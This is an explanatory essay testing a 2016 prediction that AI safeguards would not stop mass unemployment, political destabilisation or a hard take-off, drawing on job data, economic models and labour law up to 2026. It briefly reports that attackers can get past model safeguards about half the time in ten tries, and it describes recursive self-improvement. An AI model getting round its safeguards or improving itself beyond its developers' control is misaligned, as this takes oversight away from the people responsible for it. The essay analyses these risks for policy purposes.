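# Whether safeguards can prevent mass unemployment, political destabilisation and a hard take-off of AI

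## The 2016 claim and how to judge a safeguard

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software and machinery that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or steering a drone. A safeguard is any measure meant to make a harm from AI less likely or less severe. Engineers build technical safeguards into the machine or its software so that, for example, a chatbot refuses certain requests or a drone stays out of closed airspace. Institutional safeguards are rules, money or organisations, and range from unemployment benefits to arms treaties. People disagree about how much safeguards can achieve, and Khannea Suntzu's *System safeguards for A.I. are unlikely to make any difference* (2016) gives one of the bleaker answers.

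Suntzu, a left-leaning futurist and activist in the Netherlands, published the essay on 25 February 2016 on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. Suntzu wrote that mass unemployment was already happening and would get much worse, and that mass political destabilisation, for instance through terrorists' use of intelligent drones, was either here or less than a decade away. A hard take-off, in which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can tell what comes next, was no great concern for the next ten years. Suntzu concluded that there are "next to no reliable ways to protect against major calamities with AI", and supposed that we would know the outcome before 2030. Those ten years ended in February 2026. If the essay was right, job loss and destabilisation should be visible by now, and the period in which a hard take-off was no great concern has passed.

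Suntzu judged the prospects for AI safeguards by how well existing institutions work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute wanted heavy investment in "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for people. Suntzu tended to agree, but saw little hope in the world as it stood, where even protections for the most vulnerable people fail and nobody acts when the press reports it. Suntzu also expected corporations to protect their revenue from AI, which is very profitable in the short run and enriches people who are already rich and powerful. As an example, Suntzu imagined a country that shields its workers from automation, and an automation company that sues it for lost revenue under the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement of the time. Suntzu thought universities, courts, governments and charities had grown too corrupt to inspire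 any confidence. The only remedy Suntzu offered was for more people to learn about the danger and speak out.

### What others expected in 2016

Suntzu said specialists agreed on the three timings but did not name any specialists. Opinion in 2016 was more mixed, and some of the views from that year now look wrong.

The physicist Stephen Hawking held a similar view to Suntzu's on jobs. In a December 2016 *Guardian* article, reported in Price's *Stephen Hawking*, he wrote that AI would spread the job losses already seen in manufacturing to much of the middle class, and that people would keep only the jobs that depend most on care, creativity or supervision. He also linked job loss to political upheaval, arguing that people who see their ability to earn a living disappear look for a new deal, and that Trump and Brexit may have looked like one. Two years earlier he had described a take-off, in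 which an AI redesigns itself ever faster while humans, who evolve slowly, fall behind. Price also cites a February 2016 report by Citibank and the University of Oxford that put 47% of American jobs and 77% of Chinese jobs at risk of automation. Such figures estimate the share of jobs machines could do, not how many people would end up unemployed.

The White House took a calmer view in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016), the sequel to an October report on preparing for AI. It predicts higher productivity, demand for different skills, uneven effects across sectors and places, churn in the job market, and lost jobs for some workers in the short run, "and possibly longer depending on policy responses". It does not say whether the overall change will be small or large, but it does say that the jobs of drivers and cashiers, at least, will probably disappear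 or change. It recommends investment in AI, education, and help for workers in transition. In a sentence reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it also states that whether AI leads to unemployment in the long run depends on institutions and policies as well as on the technology. This contradicts Suntzu and, if correct, means that safeguards make a great deal of difference.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a series of expert assessments, had published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), in September. In the chapter on jobs, *Employment and Workplace*, the panel thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation and expected it to spread gradually through almost every sector. The report is no help on terrorists' drones, because Stone and colleagues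 focused on life in North American cities and left out military uses.

The closest thing to a poll of Suntzu's specialists is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran a few months after the essay. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave it a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Some respondents were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave that a 50% chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two answers are inconsistent, and any argument based on either number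 depends partly on how the question was worded.

According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 50% chance within thirty. Multiplying the first figure by the 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025 gives roughly a 1% chance of a very fast take-off by about 2027. This estimate is crude because it multiplies a median by an average, but it broadly fits Suntzu's view that the take-off could wait.

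AI has reached some of the survey's milestones much sooner than respondents expected in 2016, and in mathematics, at least, they were wrong by decades. They thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest, and 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and by itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI has since moved on to mathematical research.

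### What would count as each scenario

Today's AI systems are built around a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. A model becomes an agent when it is given tools and a goal and can create files, use websites or hand work to other programs with little supervision. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, which in practice means chips and data centres. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone with the hardware run and alter them.

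Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues include values and norms as well as intentions, and point out that whether a system is aligned depends on whose values are meant. Alignment does not prevent misuse, the harm that people do with AI as their tool, because a system that does what a terrorist wants is well aligned with its user.

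Mass unemployment means lasting joblessness beyond that of a severe recession, caused by lower demand for human labour. The American unemployment rate reached 10% in 2009, after the financial crisis. To count as mass unemployment, the rate would have to stay above roughly that level for years, even after output had recovered, and employers' use of machines would have to be the cause. The official rate counts only people who are looking for work, so once people give up looking, the share of adults who have a job is a better measure. Displacement means only the loss of a particular job or task to a machine. A translator who loses clients to software and retrains as a nurse has been displaced, but unemployment returns to its earlier level once the translator starts work as a nurse.

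Political destabilisation is the weakening of a government's ability to keep order, hold accepted elections or control its territory. It would count if an armed group took and held a province with weapons it could not have used without AI, or if forged recordings led the losers of an election to reject the result. A drone attack that kills fifty people would not count if the government went on governing much as before. Cause is hard to establish because governments lose territory and elections are disputed for many reasons, so one has to ask whether the same thing would have happened without AI.

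A hard take-off is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for institutions to respond. A soft take-off takes years or decades. The rise would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next round of improvements. One way to time it, based on the AI Impacts questionnaire, is to measure from when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people to when they are vastly more capable or vastly cheaper at all professions. A second sign would be a tenfold rise in the pace of technological improvement worldwide, to which the median respondent gave a 20% chance within two years. The 10% chance of vastly superior machines also covers two years rather than a few months, so it is an upper limit on the chance respondents would have given a strictly defined hard take-off. Speed is a better test than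 the "singularity" that Suntzu expected at the end of a hard take-off, because the point after which people can no longer foresee or steer what AI does to technology is much harder to observe.

### Coverage, compliance and effectiveness

The share of harm that a safeguard removes depends on its coverage (the share of relevant actors it binds), compliance (the share of those actors who obey) and its effectiveness when they obey. If the total harm is the sum of the harm to each person, the share removed is the product of these three figures. For example, a hypothetical law might make employers pay for retraining whenever they replace a worker with software. If the law binds the employers behind 90% of such dismissals, 80% of those employers comply, and the training spares 70% of the workers a long period of unemployment, it removes only about half of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504), even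 though none of the three figures looks bad by itself.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Coverage should be measured by the share of harm a safeguard reaches, because a law that exempts only a tenth of employers does little if those employers make most of the dismissals. Coverage can also shrink once a rule is in force. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn of "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with lighter rules.

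A safeguard's effectiveness depends on how persistent attackers are. Bengio (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers could still get past AI models' safeguards about half of the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has a little under a 7% chance of success. The same safeguard could therefore be reported as stopping about 93% of attempts or about half of sophisticated attackers who try ten times.

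### When one unprotected actor is enough

Half a safeguard against job loss does about half the good, but for some harms, partial protection doesn't bring a proportional benefit. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic example in 1983, in work on public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of Anarchia, a low-lying island, each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so the smallest contribution determines how well the whole island is protected, however high the others have built.

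A weakest-link risk is one that a single unprotected actor can cause. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI poses such a risk because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease that starts in one country can spread to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security protects little if criminals can use a competitor's weaker system.

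In a hypothetical example, if ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If nine of them adopt a safeguard that cuts their own chance to 0.2% and the tenth does nothing, the overall risk falls to 1 − (0.998⁹ × 0.98), or 3.7%, and more than half of it comes from the tenth developer. Even if the nine made their own systems perfectly safe, the overall risk would still be 2%, all of it from the tenth. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) likewise says that even if OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones.

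Multiplying coverage, compliance and effectiveness gets the size of this fall almost right. Coverage of 0.9, full compliance and effectiveness of 0.9 predict a drop of 81%, and the actual drop is about 80%. The prediction is badly wrong when the developer outside the safeguard is also the reckless one, which is roughly what one would expect of a developer who refuses safeguards. If the tenth developer has a 20% chance of causing disaster instead of 2%, the safeguard cuts the overall risk from 33.3% to 21.4%, little more than a third, even though coverage, compliance and effectiveness are unchanged. Risk also accumulates over time. If the original 2% is a yearly chance, the holdout alone has an 18.3% chance of causing disaster within ten years.

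Ten may also be far too few. Bengio found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. So when a leading company puts a dangerous ability behind safeguards, many more people may have a similar ability without safeguards within about a year.

In a weakest-link problem like Anarchia's, islanders gain no advantage by shirking, because anyone who builds no dyke gets no use out of the neighbours' dykes. In Brooks's two-person version, a builder gives up 1, and each person receives 2 only if both build. Someone who expects the other to build therefore does best to build too. An AI developer that skips a safeguard, however, may get ahead in the market.

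Brooks also objects to the island example itself, because an islander can wall in the whole plot, including the inland side. In Brooks's model this costs half as much again as a dyke along the coast alone, but the neighbour's low dyke then no longer matters. Some of the dangers from AI allow a similar defence. An airport can jam drones and a bank can repair its software whether or not the attackers' own machines have safeguards, so political destabilisation is only partly a weakest-link risk. Job loss is hardly one at all, because a single employer who ignores the rules cannot put a whole country out of work. One developer might be enough to cause a hard take-off, and it is difficult to say what the equivalent defence would be.

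## How AI could cause mass unemployment, and what the job data show

Mass unemployment would result from many employers' decisions. Several things have to happen after AI becomes able to do a task before a worker ends up jobless for years. AI takes over part of a job, which makes the product cheaper. Customers may then buy more of it, and new work for people may appear. Displaced workers find other jobs, search without success, stop searching, or settle for lower pay.

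### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Economists often study the early steps with a task model. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a list of tasks that people or machines perform. For a shirt, these include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and finding buyers. When a machine takes over one of these tasks, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). But the shirt becomes cheaper to make, so the firm makes more shirts and needs more people for the tasks machines can't do (the productivity effect). Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as app development, and these raise demand for labour (the reinstatement effect).

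Whether automation's displacement of workers outweighs its productivity gains depends on how good the technology is. An industry's total pay equals the value it adds multiplied by the share that goes to workers. Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value and pays its workers $60 million, and automation then cuts their share to 55%. If value added rises by 5%, total pay falls to $57.75 million, but if it rises by 15%, pay grows to $63.25 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. In this model, a mediocre AI is worse for workers than an excellent one, as long as people still have plenty of other tasks to do.

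Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation lowered American labour demand by 0.48% a year by displacing workers, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, almost cancelling the loss. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss from displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. Growth in total pay per head fell from 2.5% a year to 1.33%, partly because productivity also grew more slowly. The estimates are based on changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs cannot explain, so anything else that lowers labour's share looks like automation. If the estimates are right, displacement was already reducing labour demand faster than new tasks were raising it well before today's AI.

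How much sales grow when the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage increase in sales for a 1% price cut. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit by 30%, labour is the only cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by 30%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, sales grow by a factor of 0.7⁻ᵉ. Each unit takes 0.7 times as much labour as before, so employment changes by a factor of 0.7¹⁻ᵉ.

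| Price elasticity | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

These assumptions are generous. If labour is only half of the cost, the price falls by just 15%, and employment at an elasticity of 1.5 drops by 11% instead of rising. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to prevent a drop. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, sales do not grow and employment falls by 30%. A 30% cut in the labour needed per unit of output is also on the high side, since it means that workers produce 43% more per hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual gain at 20–60% in controlled studies but only 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

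Elasticity also changes as an industry ages. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. At first, demand was so elastic that automation added jobs. Later, customers had about as much as they wanted, and further automation cut jobs. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of the loss. It is hard to say which stage programming or legal advice has reached. Job losses in one industry also don't necessarily reduce total employment, because customers who save money on one product can spend it on others.

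Elastic demand helps people much less if AI does the extra work too. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI workers apply for positions alongside people. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points, whereas the table above shows employment rising by a fifth. Reduced hiring causes more of the rise in unemployment than dismissals do. The rise shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8, but few whole industries face demand that elastic. AI does about a third of the work in each case, and people keep their jobs only if firms can expand a great deal.

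The effect of AI on the unemployment rate depends on what displaced workers do next, as well as on how many are displaced. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 work and 25 are looking for work. The unemployment rate is 4%. AI then displaces 50 of the workers. If all 50 look for new jobs without success, the rate rises to 12%. If they all give up looking, it rises only to 4.3%. In both cases the share of adults with a job falls from 60% to 55%. If all 50 take worse-paid jobs instead, neither the unemployment rate nor the share with a job changes, and the damage appears only in wages. Retraining and wage insurance affect what happens to workers after they are displaced.

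### If AI can do nearly every task

In the usual task model, workers who lose one task can move to another. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens when workers run out of other tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task humans can.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more of them over time. In their model, one unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on) does the same work as one unit of labour on any task machines can do. While there is enough capital to cover all those tasks, people work only on the remaining ones, and their labour is scarce and well paid. Once machines can do more tasks than the existing capital can cover, some people have to do work that a machine could do. Competition then pulls everyone's wage down to what it costs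 to use a machine for the same work.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so capital supplies 82% of all working capacity (4.6 ÷ 5.6). If nobody built any more machines, wages would fall to their lowest level once machines could do 82% of tasks. With twice as much capital, the threshold would be 90%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The simulations' parameters imply that the lowest wage is a little over a third of the starting wage.

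Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- With business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and total wages roughly keep pace.
- If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output goes on to grow by 18% a year.
- If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
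- If AI quickly takes over a large batch of tasks, such as most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

If minerals or land are scarce, wages eventually fall even with business as usual. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

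Nobody is unemployed in these simulations because people in the model work at whatever wage the market offers. Real people turn down jobs that don't cover the rent, and minimum wages rule out some very low-paid jobs, so a wage collapse of this size would presumably also put many people out of work.

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker is worth only the compute needed to do the same work. If the compute needed for an hour of bookkeeping could earn $8 elsewhere, no firm will pay a human bookkeeper more than $8 an hour. Total income grows with the supply of compute, but the amount of compute needed to replace human workers does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the economy's computers together at about 10²¹ today, and cites an estimate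 that the computers could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

Labour's share of income can be close to zero while wages remain decent, if total income is large enough. Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI, since they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall to exactly what people would earn with no machines at all, because Restrepo's starting economy has no compute and his model leaves out other machinery. Workers today do have machines, and a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for land, energy and equipment. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would help to expand their supply.

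The guarantee also covers only the total, so the wage for a particular skill can still fall. If compute is plentiful and only a lack of suitable algorithms holds back automation, that wage drops suddenly once AI can do the last task that needed the skill. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and workers have time to move to other work.

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace any kind of work, including physical work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) objects that moving around and handling things takes far more compute than reasoning does, and that some physical tasks may be impossible to automate. If growth depends on such tasks, labour keeps a fixed share of income, which is half in Bara's example. If physical work can be automated but needs more compute, Restrepo's result is only delayed. In Bara's calculation, AI takes over cognitive work after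 11.5 years and physical work after 92 if compute grows by about 22% a year. If compute doubled every year, AI would take over physical work after 27 years.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a different bottleneck, which is that people will still have to check AI's work. But people learn to check work by doing routine tasks as juniors. If AI takes over those tasks, there may be fewer competent checkers just as the need for them grows.

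### What has happened to jobs since 2022

If AI is cutting jobs, the effect should appear first in occupations with high AI exposure, those where AI can do or speed up a large share of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, in firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

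They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

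The 19% measures a gap in employment between occupations, not a jobless rate. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer widens the gap by adding to employment in care work and reducing it in programming, without ever being unemployed. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, although employment in every older age group had grown.

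Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. They also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Adjusting for education could therefore hide part of AI's effect, because AI may be hurting graduates by doing what their education taught them to do.

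Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, suspect causes other than AI. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. It also tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once they allowed for that, AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

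This seriously weakens the view that AI began affecting jobs in November 2022, but does less to weaken the view that AI is reducing young people's employment now. Recent graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data miss many of the people the payroll study is about. The claims data also stop in October 2025, and the payroll gap was wider by June 2026. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline in entry-level employment was not notable until 2024. Most plausibly, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline, and AI has added to it since about 2024, though nobody knows by how much.

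So far, AI seems to have had little effect on the employment or pay of people who already have jobs. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to data on their firms. AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Frank and colleagues cite a second round of Danish surveys and official records, which still showed no measurable effect on earnings, although nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them. Earnings data of this kind would not show any effect on young people whom firms never hired.

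Firms can also hand tasks to AI without cutting the job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the exposure of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, meaning how far AI could do the tasks they listed. From the third quarter of 2023 on, the advertised jobs became less exposed. About 52% of that change came from firms shifting their hiring towards less exposed jobs, and 39% from firms rewriting the tasks in the jobs they still advertised. Most studies give each occupation a fixed exposure score, so they miss the rewriting of tasks.

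National unemployment figures show no clear AI effect yet. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), unemployment among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Unemployment among new graduates has risen more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026.

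The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with 4.9% in February 2016, when Suntzu wrote that mass unemployment was already happening. The job market is weaker than the latest rate suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the labour force. But counting all 178,000 as unemployed would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the rate, and baby boomers' retirements and the immigration crackdown are also shrinking the workforce. In the United States at least, Suntzu was wrong about 2016, and unemployment has not risen much since. The forecast could still come true by 2030, but only if the job market changes very abruptly.

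### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers blame AI for a growing number of job cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025 they attributed 54,694 planned cuts to it, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), a count of layoff announcements by a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) puts the same firm's figure for the first nine months of 2026 at 120,136, about 21% of all announced cuts. The monthly figures vary widely. In May 2026 AI was the leading reason employers gave, with 38,579 of 97,006 cuts according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026), but in September it accounted for only 3,961, or about 9%.

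There is good reason to distrust these figures, because they count announcements, which do not establish that software took over the work. Blaming AI lets a company look modern instead of admitting to a failure such as overhiring or poor sales, a practice critics call "AI washing". SIEPR adds that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments, in which case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and gains are as common as losses.

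The layoff figures could also be too low, because they leave out jobs that firms never fill, and the payroll study found reduced hiring. But the 120,136 reported cuts are fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

### Forecasts of job loss

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers (some 15 million people) over ten years. IBTimes UK reports that the bank previously estimated 6% to 7%, and that its baseline assumes AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Most of the displaced workers may well find other work.

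Multiplying the share of workers displaced each year by the time each spends looking for a job gives a rough estimate of how much the forecast would add to unemployment. If AI displaces 0.9% of workers a year and each needs six months to find new work, the unemployment rate rises by about 0.45 percentage points. If ten years of these losses come within two years and each search takes a year, the rate rises by 4.5 points, from 4% to 8.5%. Goldman's economists warn that a recession could concentrate the losses like this, because firms facing weak demand may automate faster to save on labour.

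Other forecasts vary widely. The economist Samuel Tombs, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of AI and partly because of higher interest rates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%. Even if all the workers displaced in Goldman's forecast kept looking for work and none ever found it, the rate would be only about 13%, so Amodei must expect AI to take over far more work than Goldman does.

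The job data cannot settle this disagreement, because they show the effects of earlier and weaker AI systems. Frank and colleagues, who doubt that AI caused the job losses seen so far, note that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace has held, the best models of December 2026 can handle tasks about four times as long as the best models could in June, when the payroll data end.

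## Safeguards that keep people in work

An employer that could replace a worker with AI may keep the worker if dismissal is slow or expensive enough, or if a tax cancels the saving. Training or a subsidy may help workers who lose their jobs find new ones sooner. Governments have used most of these measures against recessions and foreign competition, so evaluations exist. Nearly all predate today's AI.

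### Slowing dismissal

China has done much to apply ordinary dismissal law to AI. Under Article 40 of its Labour Contract Law, an employer may end a contract with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and talks about changing it have failed. Several companies have argued that AI is such a change, but courts and arbitrators in at least four cities have rejected the argument. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double severance.

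In Beijing, a company dismissed a map data collector it had employed since 2009 after switching to automated collection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators and two courts held that adopting AI is a business decision and that the employer should bear its foreseeable risks. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss*. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a supervisor named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month until other models took over the work. Zhou refused a lower post at 15,000 yuan and lost the job. The court ruled that such a large pay cut was not a reasonable offer. According to Fortune (2026), the court also barred companies from dismissing people or cutting their pay unilaterally because of technological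 progress. In Yantai, a court found that a company had decided a cashier was unfit for any other post before beginning talks, according to the local news site 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026). The court also found no proof that the new finance software had made it necessary to abolish the job.

The workers in these cases won money but did not get their jobs back. A case from Guangzhou shows that such awards may do little to deter employers. 赵 (2026), in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, reports that a company had already paid a graphic designer about 41,000 yuan, including a little over 8,000 in place of a month's notice. The court ordered it to pay about 35,000 more, roughly four months' pay. If AI can do the designer's work at negligible cost, the company recovers that extra sum in saved wages in about four months.

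The Guangzhou judge also declined to set a general rule. Courts have to ask whether the replacement was foreseeable and within the employer's control, and whether the work has gone for good, with no chance of retraining or transfer. The designer's skills were still useful to the company. As AI improves, more employers may be able to show that they have nothing left for the worker to do. Taylor Wessing points out that Article 41 also allows larger redundancies after major technological innovation. Stephen G. lists quieter ways around the law, such as leaving posts empty and using short contracts or agency labour. Few workers go to arbitration, partly because they fear a record of it will put off future employers. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar quoted in WWNO's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), doubts that the state has the capacity or the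 interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

The General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, has since issued an 18-point plan on AI and employment, dated 16 October 2026 and published a week later. It includes an "unemployment buffer period", in which a firm that introduces AI on a large scale warns the affected workers early and helps them into other roles. 世界新聞網's *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業* calls this a requirement, but the wording in IT之家's *國务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应* only encourages firms to explore it.

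The plan's provision on risk assessments is firmer. According to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, it covers AI projects that could significantly affect jobs in fields with market-access requirements. Officials already control entry to those fields, so they could presumably hold up a project that failed its assessment. Most of the other firm instructions are for government departments, which are to monitor job losses, prepare for large-scale unemployment and pay unemployment insurance to those who qualify. The plan also calls for caution in labour-intensive industries and for using AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. But it is guidance, not a statute, so an employer that offers no buffer period breaks no new law. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement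 risks* reports that local governments are to apply the plan according to local conditions. Local officials are under pressure to keep business growing. The plan is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

American law does less to prevent dismissals, but it requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Notice helps if people use it to start looking for work. In the earlier estimate based on Goldman Sachs's forecast, six-month job searches added 0.45 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If everyone got two months' notice and searched as effectively during it as they would once unemployed, the increase would fall to 0.3 points. The real benefit is smaller because the rule doesn't cover small employers or gradual cuts.

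In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large American companies report layoffs due to AI to the Department of Labor. These reports would help governments decide where to send help, though they would not save jobs by themselves. They would also rely on employers' own explanations for job cuts, which are already unreliable. In *China is planning for AI's job shock. America isn't*, published in The Straits Times, columnist Catherine Thorbecke says companies should also publish data on how AI changes tasks. Such data could reveal work that had moved to AI without layoffs.

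Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, lets firms cut hours instead of staff. If a firm with 100 workers has a fifth less work, it can put everyone on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20 people. The state normally replaces 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, so a childless worker who took home €2,000 a month would get about €1,840 on a four-day week. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits the scheme with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. Another cause, according to Burda and Hunt's *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (2011), was that German firms had hired cautiously during the preceding boom and so had fewer people to dismiss.

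Short-time work suits a recession because the work comes back. If AI permanently takes over a fifth of the work, the state would have to pay the subsidy for ever or let the dismissals happen later. German law therefore restricts the ordinary scheme to temporary losses of work. A separate version is for workers whose jobs have permanently gone, and pays them for up to a year while they look for new ones.

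### Moving workers to other jobs

Retraining has a mixed record in the United States. In a large randomised trial of the main federal programmes for adults and displaced workers, access to funding for training did not raise earnings within 30 months (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*).

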